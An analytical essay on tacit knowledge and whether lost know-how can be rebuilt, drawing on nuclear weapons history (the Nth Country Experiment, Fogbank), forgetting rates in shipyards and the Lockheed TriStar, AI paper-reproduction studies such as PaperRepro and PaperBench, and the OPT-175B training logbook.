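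Two Livermore tests failed in 1953, and a hydrogen bomb test the following year released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Dennis argues from the 1953 failures that well-trained people with full access to secret documents may still lack the skill to make a weapon, though he acknowledges that Livermore's novel designs were part of the problem.

| Team | Members with Los Alamos experience | Documents | First test |
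|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About twenty in the wartime mission | A manual from memory and the papers Fuchs had taken | Success, after more than five years |
| Soviet Union | None | A detailed description from Fuchs | Success, after four years |
| Livermore | A few | Los Alamos's own files | Failure, after about seven months |

Livermore's first test failed and the Soviet Union's succeeded, even though Livermore had the most documents and experienced people and the Soviet Union had the fewest. Livermore tried something new after seven months, while the British and Soviet teams spent years preparing to set off a bomb very like one that had already worked. A failure also mattered less to Livermore. A country that has spent years producing enough plutonium for its first bomb has a strong reason to be sure of the design before using that plutonium. The result of a first test therefore depends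 heavily on how long a team waits and how ambitious it is, and only partly on how much skill it began with.

Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded too, at least up to the mid-1990s, when MacKenzie and Spinardi reviewed the record. They accepted that this counted against any strong claim that the skill is local to the people who first developed it. But they argued that the later programmes had still faced the difficulties and had worked through them before the test. Dennis expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but not to stop. Britain's failures happened in the workshops, where they cost far less than a failed explosion would have.

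The successful tests leave little doubt that a competent, well-funded organisation can recover this kind of know-how within a few years without the original team. Even "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons", which makes the uninvention argument, concedes that reinventing the bomb would be easier than inventing it was.

### Three physicists and a library

Livermore later ran an experiment that seems to show that newcomers need no special know-how, at least to design a bomb. In the spring of 1964 it asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next.

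The National Security Archive (2025) has published the records that the government has released. The participants could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the organisers feared that a look of surprise might reveal information. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and put the design through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They believed the design was credible without a real test.

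It is less clear whether anyone else believed this. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told them afterwards that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. But in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, found no sign in the declassified report that anyone except the participants expected the design to work as they predicted. Two reviewers from the laboratory had checked it with secret computer codes, got different numbers, and thought the participants' confidence in the size of the explosion "unwarranted". Wellerstein's own hunch was that the bomb would have yielded no more than a few kilotons, if it exploded at all.

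Records the Archive released in 2025 somewhat strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. Frank told officials at the time that it had, and a State Department notice called the result a workable design. Neither document gives the basis for that judgment, and the government still withholds the technical conclusions. The experts apparently thought the design would produce a nuclear explosion but did not trust the team behind it to predict the yield. That would fit what weapon designers said about their own work, that they needed judgment most for knowing how far to trust a calculation.

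The participants also had help that a real newcomer would lack. When they wanted an experimental result, they described the experiment in writing, and anonymous bomb designers sent back the likely result, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). When officials asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Like the Soviet and British teams, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They could also read twenty years of work published since 1943.

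Nobody built anything in the experiment, so it can't support Nautilus's conclusion that fissile material, not know-how, limited a country that wanted the bomb. The report assumed that the imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants, workshops and a plutonium industry with several hundred employees. The British, too, could describe the principle and components of a bomb in 1947, and most of their difficulties came when they tried to make them. Frank himself thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer the understanding behind them.

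### What the British had learned by being there

The gaps in the British manual reflected the division of labour at Los Alamos. Everyone in the British mission could learn what the bomb consisted of and why it worked, because people discussed these things across the laboratory. But people learned the skills for a particular job only by doing it, so the mission brought home no skill in jobs that none of its members had done. Penney had studied what the bomb would do to a city, which did little to prepare him to run the factories and workshops that would make one.

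Countries seem to have understood that their own scientists needed to learn by taking part in the work. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) finds that nearly every successful nuclear programme, including Britain's, sent some of its scientists to train in foreign laboratories in its early years, and hardly any recruited foreigners for important work. Physicists had learned the same lesson with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers on it, but in the 1930s only people who had already built one could build another elsewhere. Dennis recounts that when Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists in the United States, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

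Britain's scientists had better access to the original project than observers normally get. They did part of the work, some led groups, and one had kept papers. They still expected the manual to spare Britain most of what Los Alamos had been through. They could describe the bomb accurately, but until they tried to build it, they could not reliably tell which procedures they had never learned.

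## What was forgotten when production stopped: ships, airliners and a warhead material

The British had never learned the procedures they lacked. When a factory stops making something, its staff have already done the whole job routinely, and the question is how much of that ability remains when orders return. One such case is the warhead material Fogbank, whose composition and purpose are classified, although much of its production history is public. Economists have studied shipyards and an aircraft maker more closely, and have tried to estimate how much experience an organisation loses per month.

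### Restarting Fogbank

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank from 1975 to 1989 for the W76, a warhead that the Navy carries on its submarine missiles. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the facility. In 2000 the NNSA began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again.

The main public source on the warhead material Fogbank is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress. It found that the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of how Fogbank was made in the 1980s, and that almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The production plant was gone too, and only a small pilot plant for making test quantities remained.

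The NNSA knew all this in 2000 and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process before full production. In the meantime its staff would practise in the pilot plant, and the agency would consider developing a substitute material.

The new plant, the first manufacturing facility built at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late because the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and the agency imposed stricter safety requirements at a late stage. The pilot plant ran until 2003, when the agency moved the money to other warheads. Staff resumed work there in 2004 and found that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product, but they did less of this work than they had intended. The agency had already dropped the substitute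 in 2000 because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, nobody could yet show with computer models that the substitute would behave identically, and the agency was confident that it could make Fogbank, having made it before. The agency had itself warned against this reasoning, "we did it before so we can do it again", in its review of an earlier refurbishment.

In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, which gave Fogbank priority at the laboratories and factories, but the first refurbished warhead was not ready until September 2008, a year late.

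GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing Fogbank production and $23 million on the substitute, which the agency had revived in 2007. The other $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby and its technicians in practice while they had no warheads to assemble. (The $92 million sometimes quoted counts the substitute twice.) At the time, the agency estimated that the whole W76 programme would cost about $3.1 billion, so the overrun was roughly 2 per cent of the total. The $22 million is the closest figure to the cost of the missing know-how, although it leaves out the new plant and the earlier work in the pilot plant.

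### How much of the delay was forgetting

People disagreed at the time about whether any knowledge had been lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported in May 2009 that engineers at Oak Ridge had tried for several years to duplicate the material and failed. It treated the delay as support for long-standing fears that expertise was disappearing as Cold War staff retired. The NNSA's spokesman replied that the department had not lost its crucial skills. In August the agency also denied having lost the recipe, in a list of questions and answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces in full. The agency said that starting to make any complex material involves similar difficulties, but admitted that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the job.

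The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agreed with the agency on this point, arguing that GAO had found terrible mismanagement rather than a lack of technical expertise. GAO did blame management for most of the trouble, and noted that the new plant's one-year delay matched the warhead's almost exactly.

The dates let us roughly separate the two causes. The new plant started up around the spring of 2006, and the NNSA later said that it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. Relearning the process in the new plant therefore took about two years, as the agency had originally allowed. The delay in building the plant explains why the warhead missed its date. The two years are a better measure of the time lost to the halt in production, but they overstate it, since even the original staff with complete records would have needed some time to get a new plant working.

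Both sides also had something to gain. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing replacement warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. The group, which favours disarmament, thinks the episode proved that refurbishment works when it gets enough attention. The NNSA was answering an audit that had severely criticised it.

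### An impurity nobody had noticed

Los Alamos, the laboratory responsible for designing the refurbished warhead's nuclear package, published its own account in its Nuclear Weapons Journal in 2009. The title was *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, so at least some people in the weapons complex thought there had been knowledge to lose.

The new team ran into production failures much like those the original makers had noted, and eventually traced them to having too little of an impurity. The old purification process had left some of it behind, which slightly altered the material's structure, and a later stage of production depended on that alteration. Nobody had known this, so nobody had documented the impurity, tested for it or controlled the amount. The new plant purified its ingredients more thoroughly, which made its product worse. The team then worked out how much of the impurity the process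 needed, added it in a separate step and monitored it.

This may not have been knowledge at all, even tacit knowledge. A visitor to a working laser in the 1970s could see and copy its short electrical lead. The makers of Fogbank did not know why their method worked, so interviewing them all when they retired would not have revealed the reason. Better records might have helped, but only if they had included a chemical analysis detailed enough to compare the old ingredients with the new. As long as Y-12 bought the same ingredients and purified them in the same way, the impurity was present without anyone having to know about it. When the plant closed, the country lost a working arrangement of materials and equipment, which the people who ran it could have described accurately without mentioning the impurity.

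This makes Fogbank weaker evidence for the decay of human skill than its reputation suggests. It is good evidence for a different danger, that someone restarting an old process will improve a step without knowing what else depends on it. It also shows that such a loss need not be permanent, since the new team gained an explicit account of something the original makers had never understood. The NNSA says that the new material is "as good as, if not better than, the original product", though it would be unlikely to say that the material was worse.

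### A formula for fading experience

The Fogbank case cannot show how fast know-how fades, because production had stopped for more than a decade and nobody can say whether a two-year gap would have done less damage. Estimating a rate requires an organisation that makes the same thing many times, at a varying pace, and records the labour each unit took.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* traces the learning curve to T. P. Wright, who noticed in 1936 that aircraft needed less labour and material as their makers built more of them. Engineers came to accept a rule of thumb that each doubling of the total built cuts the inputs per aircraft by 20 per cent. Unit cost is then proportional to E^−b, where E is the number of units already built. A 20 per cent saving per doubling corresponds to b = 0.32, because 2^−0.32 is about 0.80.

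This formula treats experience as permanent. A factory that built a hundred aircraft, closed for ten years and reopened would carry on as if it had closed the night before. To allow for forgetting, economists replace E with a stock of effective experience that shrinks a little every month:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is effective experience in month t, q(t) is the number of units made that month, and λ is the retention rate, the share of last month's experience that still counts. Unit cost is now proportional to K^−b. If λ is 1, no experience is lost, and K is the total built so far. If λ is 0.95, a unit made a year ago counts for about half as much as one made today.

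The effect of a production halt depends heavily on the monthly retention rate, λ. Suppose a factory stops for twelve months and then resumes making the same product, with b = 0.32 and λ constant throughout. If λ = 0.95, the factory keeps 0.95^12, or 54 per cent, of its experience. Its first new unit then costs 0.54^−0.32 times as much as the last old one, an increase of about 22 per cent. If λ = 0.75, it keeps 0.75^12, or 3 per cent, and the first new unit costs about three times as much as the last old one.

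A factory that forgets quickly also recovers quickly. If output is steady, K stops growing at q/(1−λ), where each month's production only replaces what fades. With λ = 0.95 that ceiling is twenty months' worth of output. With λ = 0.75 it is only four months' worth, so the factory never relied on work much older than last season's. Suppose both factories were at their ceilings before the halt and restart at full speed. Three months after restarting, costs in both are 17 or 18 per cent above the old level. After a year, they are still about 10 per cent above it in the factory with λ = 0.95, but only 1 per cent above it in the other.

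This slightly understates the setback from fast forgetting, since a factory whose costs have tripled would need three times the labour to restart at full speed, but the general point holds. In the formula, people can always relearn as they first learned, by producing. The uninvention argument is that they sometimes cannot. Even a very low λ therefore describes a deep but temporary loss of efficiency, not a craft that has died out.

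### The Liberty ships

American shipyards built great numbers of Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. Because many yards built to one design, the programme became a favourite case for measuring learning. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used it to measure forgetting. Studies of this kind estimate λ by finding the value that makes K the best predictor of the yards' actual productivity.

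In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut quotes César Hidalgo, who studies how knowledge spreads through economies. Hidalgo's summary of research by Argote, Beckman and Epple puts the loss of knowledge they found at 15 to 25 per cent a month. At the higher rate, a shipyard that closed for a year would have lost almost everything it had learned.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate of forgetting from primary records in the National Archives. The records were detailed enough for him to account for changes in the mix of ships a yard was building, try other forms of the learning curve, and examine whether forgetting was related to labour turnover. He found much less forgetting than earlier work had, and concluded that the rate "may well be zero".

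The mix of ships affects the estimate of retention. If a yard switches from a simple ship to a complicated one, each ship takes more labour. In a model that treats all ships as alike, the extra labour can only be counted as forgetting, so retention looks low even if every welder remembers his job.

Hidalgo reports Thompson's result as a loss of 3 to 6 per cent a month. Thompson's own summary is the safer guide, and it does not rule out a rate of zero. The two are hard to reconcile, since a loss of 6 per cent a month leaves only about half after a year. Thompson tried several forms of the curve, which may have given different answers.

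| Monthly loss | Where it comes from | Experience left after a year's halt | Cost of the next unit (b = 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, upper end | 3% | 3.0 times the old cost |
| 15% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, lower end | 14% | 1.9 times |
| 6% | Thompson as Hidalgo reports him, upper end | 48% | 1.27 times |
| 3% | Thompson as Hidalgo reports him, lower end | 69% | 1.12 times |
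| 0% | Thompson's own summary | 100% | No change |

These figures all come from the same wartime shipbuilding programme, and they vary too widely to justify applying any one of them elsewhere.

Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, studied Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme, where output per worker rose impressively. He found that the gains were strongly associated with increases in capital per worker and with a fall in quality, which he measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the lives of its crew. Earlier studies had therefore probably credited experience with some gains that came from equipment and haste, which don't fade as a skill does. If the yards learned less from experience than those studies suggested, estimates of how fast that experience disappeared are also in doubt.

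### The Lockheed TriStar

The wartime figures are hard to interpret partly because demand for ships was so strong. In Benkard's example, when output is smooth, a factory that learns at 20 per cent per doubling and forgets nothing can produce the same data as one that learns at 25 per cent and forgets 5 per cent. Only large swings in production make it possible to tell the two apart, and few products have had larger swings than the L-1011 TriStar.

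Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984, in competition with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Yearly output ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft. Lockheed gave Benkard its figures for the direct labour used on each aircraft, excluding major parts such as the wings, which it bought from subcontractors.

Labour hours followed a textbook learning curve for the first 112 aircraft. The 112th, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. After that the hours went up. They reached a new peak with the 181st aircraft, which should have needed about 194,000 hours if no experience had been lost and hours had kept falling by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output.

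Benkard considered two obvious explanations for the peak in hours per aircraft, but neither fits its timing. A strike at the end of 1977 came when Lockheed was building hardly any aircraft, and it ended long before the peak in March 1980. Lockheed might also have kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, which would have inflated the hours per aircraft. But then the peak should have come when output was lowest, and it came when output was high again.

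Forgetting fits the timing better. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell, and when orders recovered it often could not get the same people back. Its agreement with the machinists' union made this worse by letting senior workers claim better jobs that opened up and push junior workers out of theirs during layoffs. A single vacancy might move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. A company like this can lose a great deal of skill in a year without losing many staff, because so many of them have moved to jobs they don't yet know how to do.

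A change in the aircraft could also explain the rise in labour. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a new version, the L-1011-500, with a shorter fuselage, fewer doors and a different cargo hold. Its introduction overlapped with the rise in labour, and skills from the older versions may not have carried over completely. Lockheed built several versions at once on the same line, so Benkard could compare them directly and allow for this. He found support for both effects, with experience fading over time and part of it not transferring to the new model. This makes the TriStar the stronger evidence that organisations forget, at least where the product is built mostly by hand and the workforce keeps changing. But the evidence comes from one company and one aircraft, in a decade when the airline business was in chaos.

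### What the retention rate mixes together

"Forgetting" is a slightly misleading name for what these studies measure because, as Benkard says, a company may lose experience even though no individual has forgotten anything. If a novice replaces an experienced riveter, the company gets worse at riveting, even though the riveter still has the skill and may be working for another company nearby.

Individuals get worse at things they stop doing. Aircraft workers may spend up to four weeks on one assembly, in which case they repeat the job only about thirteen times a year. Benkard thinks it plausible that some of the loss came from individuals forgetting, but his figures cannot show how much. They also cannot show how much came from the disruption of group routines, such as who checks whose work and in what order the parts arrive. Layoffs break up these routines and remove people at the same time,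 so the data show a single fall in productivity with several possible causes.

How to prevent the loss depends on its cause. If the cause is turnover, the remedy is to keep the staff, as Pantex did at a cost of $24 million while it waited for Fogbank. If people lose skills through disuse, keeping them on the payroll won't help unless they also practise. If the product has changed, the old skills may be intact but no longer apply.

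Loss through turnover can also begin before production ends. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, describes how the number of nuclear science students in Germany fell sharply after the government decided to phase out nuclear power over about fifteen years. Few people want to train for an industry that is due to close, so student numbers fell even though the regulator still needed experts until the last reactor shut down. A formula that links experience only to past output would not capture this loss, because the reactors were still running.

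The formula fits research even less well. It assumes that the product stays the same, so that a rise in the hours per unit means the producer has got worse. A research team never makes the same discovery twice. If its second result takes twice as long as its first, the team may have lost some skill, or the second problem may have been harder, and there is no equivalent of the 112th TriStar to compare it with. Thompson's difficulty with the mix of ships was a milder form of this problem.

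It isn't even clear which way the error would run. Much of what a researcher learns is general, such as how to design a fair comparison or when to distrust a result, and there is no particular reason for this knowledge to fade at the same rate as a shipyard's routines. But knowledge of how one system behaves may become useless as soon as the system changes, even if nobody forgets it. A figure such as λ = 0.95 can therefore only be an assumption to try out for a halted AI project. The routine parts of the work, such as preparing data or restarting a failed run, come closest to what the shipyard and aircraft studies measured, because people repeat them often enough for someone to time them before and after a break.

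## What machine learning papers leave out

Shipyards and aircraft makers can measure forgetting because they repeat the same job. In machine learning, researchers can instead measure what a published paper leaves out by having a competent stranger write a program that gets the same result, without seeing the original code. Each choice the paper doesn't settle is a gap in the written record. The people who tried to build Collins's laser from documents were in the same position, but a failed attempt could take months. A small machine learning experiment takes hours, and anyone can compare the results.

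Researchers first did this by hand. Gundersen and Kjensmo published a survey of reproducibility in AI in 2018, and NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, ran a reproducibility programme in 2019. AI systems that read papers and write code have since made it practical to do the same for dozens of papers, and to vary how much the reader sees.

### Tacit knowledge as undetermined decisions

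Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system of this kind, PaperRepro, and defined tacit knowledge in a way that software can work with. Reproducing a paper takes many decisions, such as how to clean the data or which loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) to use. An agent, meaning a language model that can write and run programs, tries to settle them with more and more material:

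- R0 is the text of the paper.
- R1 adds the papers it cites, with their code.
- R2 adds what happens when the agent runs its own attempt, including error messages, training logs and scores.
- R3 adds the papers, code and results of a wider group of researchers who work in a similar way.

A decision counts as tacit if the agent can settle it from R3 but not from R0. The stage at which the agent first succeeds determines the kind of tacit knowledge, using Collins's names for the kinds.

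| Kind | What the agent needs, for Li and colleagues | Their example | What Collins meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Code from cited papers | A component reused from earlier work | Unwritten, but possible to write down |
| Somatic | Results of running its own attempt | Judging from a training log whether the code is right | Skill held in the body |
| Collective | Code and results from the wider community | Standard ways of preparing data | Shared practice that nobody can yet write down |

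Collins sorted tacit knowledge by why people have not written it down, while Li and colleagues sort it by what it takes to recover it, and the two orderings don't match. PaperRepro is a program with no body, and at the "somatic" stage it reads error messages and edits code. The "collective" kind is even further from Collins, because PaperRepro writes this knowledge down as short entries, each giving a pattern, when it applies and what to do. By Collins's standard, anything a program can write down this way was already relational knowledge.

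The definition counts only the decisions that R3 settles. It excludes knowledge that nothing could recover, so the study would not have detected a permanent loss. Under this definition, the amount of tacit knowledge in a paper also depends on who reads it. A better-informed agent settles more decisions from the text alone, just as a laser physicist got more out of Collins's circuit diagrams than a layman would have.

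### How PaperRepro fills a gap

The system works in four steps, and the last three correspond to the three kinds of knowledge.

1. It looks for close relatives of the target paper. From the cited papers with public code, it summarises the sections on methods and experiments, and five language-model reviewers rank the papers by how useful their code would be. A paper's score is its average rank plus half the standard deviation of its ranks, so disagreement counts against it. PaperRepro keeps only the best few. Keeping two worked best on hard tasks and keeping four on easier ones.
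2. It compares the target with each relative, component by component, and marks each component as one to copy, one to change or one to write from scratch. If several relatives offer the same component, it takes the one from the closest relative, with a bonus of 0.15 for code it can copy unchanged. This produces a first draft.
3. It runs the draft, compares the score with the one in the paper, edits the code and runs it again, until the difference is small enough or the budget runs out.
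4. It applies general lessons that it has drawn up beforehand. To get these, it sorts a large set of training papers into groups with similar code, reproduces every paper in a group, and has a language model look for recurring patterns. It keeps a pattern only if it appears in about half the group's papers and improves results on a separate set.

The clearest example of a single decision comes from PGL, a method for recommending products that builds a graph by linking each item to the items most similar to it. A programmer has to decide whether to compute this graph once or keep recomputing it as the model learns. Of two earlier methods, FREEDOM uses a fixed graph, while LATTICE uses a changing one. PaperRepro gave FREEDOM a weight of 0.45 and LATTICE 0.37, and the bonus for copying raised FREEDOM's weight to 0.60. PaperRepro therefore chose the fixed graph, which PGL's own code also uses.

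One sentence could have recorded this choice, as with the length of the lead in Collins's laser. PaperRepro also made the choice without learning which kind of graph works better. It followed the more closely related work, much as a new student picks up the habits of a research group. A random guess between the two options would have been right half the time, so the scores over many papers are better evidence than this example.

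### What each step was worth

Li and colleagues used 261 papers on recommendation, time series and graph learning, divided into ten tasks. They kept 40 for the final test, choosing papers released in 2025 or later to reduce the chance that the language model had seen them in training. For each paper they ran the agent's program and the authors' own code, and expressed the difference between the two scores as a percentage of the larger one. A program that did not run counted as a gap of 100 per cent. Every system they compared used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, and had two hours per attempt.

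The average gap was about 80 per cent for ReAct, a general-purpose agent, and about 35 per cent for AutoReproduce, the best of the earlier systems, which also takes code from cited papers. For PaperRepro it was 10 per cent, ranging from 3 per cent on long-term forecasting to 25 per cent on anomaly detection. All three used the same language model, so the improvement came from the extra material and how PaperRepro used it.

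They then removed one step at a time, in two of the three fields:

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap in recommendation | Gap in time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without comparing components ("relational") | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without general lessons ("collective") | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting close relatives | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and revising ("somatic") | 49.6% | 52.3% |

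Running and revising the code made the largest difference, but the figures don't quite support the conclusion that most of what papers omit is a knack people acquire only in practice. Without the third step, nobody corrects ordinary programming errors, and a single crash counts as a gap of 100 per cent. Some of the increase therefore probably has nothing to do with omissions from the paper. The steps also depend on each other. In both fields, the four increases add up to more than 100 percentage points, so they can't be separate shares of the missing knowledge.

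The third step creates another difficulty. The agent revises its code until its score is close to the published one, and is then graded on how close that score is to the score of the authors' code, so it could reach the right number through the wrong decision. As a partial check, three experts per task read the programs and rated how faithful and complete they were. PaperRepro averaged 8.5 out of 10 and AutoReproduce 6.2, which suggests that many of the recovered decisions were right or close to it.

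Li and colleagues also gave the general lessons drawn up with one language model to four others, and all four models improved. Lessons from a smaller model even helped larger ones. The researchers did not test whether humans could use the lessons, but the entries are in ordinary technical English.

### Agents and people on the same papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier OpenAI comparison that included human participants, uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. An agent receives the text of a paper and has to write code for all its experiments without looking at the original code. The organisers then run the agent's code on a fresh machine, which prevents the agent from simply typing in the published numbers.

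One of each paper's original authors helped break its replication down into a tree of requirements. Across the 20 papers, the lowest level has 8,316 requirements, each graded pass or fail. Each concerns whether the code looks correct, whether an experiment ran, or whether the result matched the paper. The grades are combined up the tree by weighted averages into a single score. Grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours, so a language model does it. Tested against human graders, the model scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 means full agreement and random guessing gets about 0.49.

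The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, against 26.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1 model. The model led early on but hardly improved after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading, and overtook it after about 24 hours.

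Those scores are from April 2025, and the models are long out of date. Li and colleagues report that a later system, DeepCode, beat human experts on key PaperBench measures. In their own tests, although these were of a competitor to their system, DeepCode left an average gap of about 53 per cent, so doing well on one set of papers evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

Some later work uses only part of PaperBench. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, tests agents on a small selection of its papers and has graders judge the code without running it. This is much cheaper, but o1 scored far higher on the code-only version (43.4 per cent) than on the full benchmark, and Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two sets of scores (0.48). Plausible code often fails to produce the published result, so code-only scores are weak evidence of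 whether an agent has recovered the decisions that matter.

PaperBench is also a poor measure of what authors omit, because its organisers supplied much of it. They excluded papers with too little detail, asked authors to clear up ambiguities, and gave the answers to every agent and human participant. Many of the papers contain a long list of experiments, and 48 hours may not have been enough to complete them, so we can't conclude from the human score that 59 per cent of the knowledge was tacit.

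The clarifications are more informative than the scores. The organisers had chosen papers with enough detail, but they still wrote a supplement for every one, although part of each supplement only marked some experiments as outside the task. The authors were able to answer the organisers' questions, so they could explain what their papers had left out. Their code could not always have replaced these answers, since Starace and colleagues found that it was often incomplete or contained bugs.

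### What engineers don't write down

Researchers at least write papers for strangers, whereas people inside a company write mainly for colleagues, who can ask when something is unclear. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who maintained machine learning systems at different organisations, in fields such as banking, advertising and self-driving cars. Seven described problems with knowledge that only their more experienced colleagues had.

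One engineer said the team learned faster than it could document. Even when people wrote things down, there were too many versions for anyone to want to read, and the notes would "disappear to the ether". At another company, nobody touched certain parts of a working system because the developer who knew most about them had left. A third engineer had inherited old models with so little documentation that it was hard to say what they should be doing. Companies also lost rules about which data values were acceptable when the employees who knew the rules left.

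In most of these cases the software went on working, and the loss became a problem only when somebody had to change something.

Engineers on call receive automatic warnings whenever data or predictions look unusual, and their judgment about which ones matter is a better candidate for knowledge that is hard to write down. Most warnings don't matter, and one engineer estimated that 90 per cent needed no immediate action. At another company, newcomers panicked during their first shift, so the team assigned two people to each rotation, one of whom watched and asked questions. Nuclear weapon designers trained their successors in much the same way. But the company with paired shifts had also built a tool that recorded how often staff ignored each warning, so it was already turning part of that judgment into data.

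The documents that do exist may also be unreliable. One engineer said in an interview that people commonly "just try everything and then backfit some nice-sounding explanation for why it works". A record written this way could be complete and still mislead readers, because nobody had tested the explanation. As with Fogbank, asking the original staff would not reveal the real reason, but repeating the experiments might.

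Shankar and colleagues report complaints rather than measurements, and they did not estimate how long it took anyone to recover what a departing colleague knew. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before AI systems could do much of the documentation, and concern ordinary business software. They show that machine learning teams fail to write down a good deal, but not that the team behind a frontier model would have trouble working out again what it had left unwritten.

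### Trial and error at full scale

The argument that a technology could be uninvented depends on there being knowledge that people can get only from other people. PaperRepro came within 10 per cent of the results in its 40 test papers, on average, without any contact with the people who wrote them. It relied on related code and trial and error. At least in these fields, most of what authors leave out of a paper seems to be knowledge that they could have written down and that others could rediscover if it were lost.

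PaperRepro had favourable conditions, though, because in recommendation and time series more than 70 per cent of the code in its first drafts was copied or adapted from related papers. There is far less public code related to a frontier developer's unpublished methods. After a halted run, the most closely related code would be in the developer's own archive, and it would help only if nobody had deleted it along with the models.

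Trials were also short and inexpensive. PaperRepro's attempts took at most two hours each, and PaperBench had left out any paper whose experiments needed more than one machine. A frontier training run can take months and cost many millions of dollars. If a team needs twenty trials to find a setting that nobody wrote down, it will finish in under two days at two hours per trial, but at a month per trial it will need more than a year and a half and may run out of money first. Developers avoid this by testing most choices on small models, so the most expensive choices to rediscover are those whose effects appear only at full size.

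Trial and error also requires the team to notice that something is wrong. An engineer told Shankar and colleagues about a change that reversed the labels in a system's data. A coworker happened to spot the mistake while reading the code. It would have lowered accuracy only slightly, and the engineer could think of no test that would have caught it. PaperRepro had an exact published score to match. Staff who remember only roughly how good the deleted models were could recognize a serious failure, but they might accept a slightly low result and never look for the missing decision.

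Even a perfect reproduction covers only the experiment the authors chose to publish. It doesn't show how they knew which ideas to drop or what they would have tried next. To continue the research after a halt, rather than just repeat its last result, a team would also need that judgment.

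## What published training logs and recipes pass on

A paper about a new model mostly describes the settings that worked. A log that staff keep during training also contains the settings that failed and, sometimes, the reasons staff changed them, so it should preserve more of their judgment. *ML Engineering* (2024), an online guide for people who train large models, lists several logs that developers have published since 2021 and recommends reading them as one of the best ways to learn to handle an unstable run.

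### The OPT-175B logbook

Meta's staff kept a 114-page logbook while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. The company released the logbook with all its other notes on the project, as it announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. One reader, who posts online as nharada, called the logbook "the true secret sauce" because it contained tricks that people don't usually publish.

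Much of the trouble came from hardware. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that the run used 992 graphics processors and that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, staff paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software also restarted the run automatically at least 70 times. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, calculates that the job ran for only 52 to 59 per cent of the period.

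Replacing a broken machine is tedious but easy to describe. The staff needed more judgment when the loss, or error, began to climb and did not come back down. They found that the run usually recovered if they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, the size of the change the software makes to the weights at each step. To choose the checkpoint, they looked at two other measurements:

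- The software stored the weights in a compact format that cannot represent very small numbers, so it multiplied the loss by a scaling factor before working out the changes. It lowered the factor automatically when the results grew too large for the format. When the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash to zero.
- The numbers coming out of the model's last layer tended to jump at the same time.

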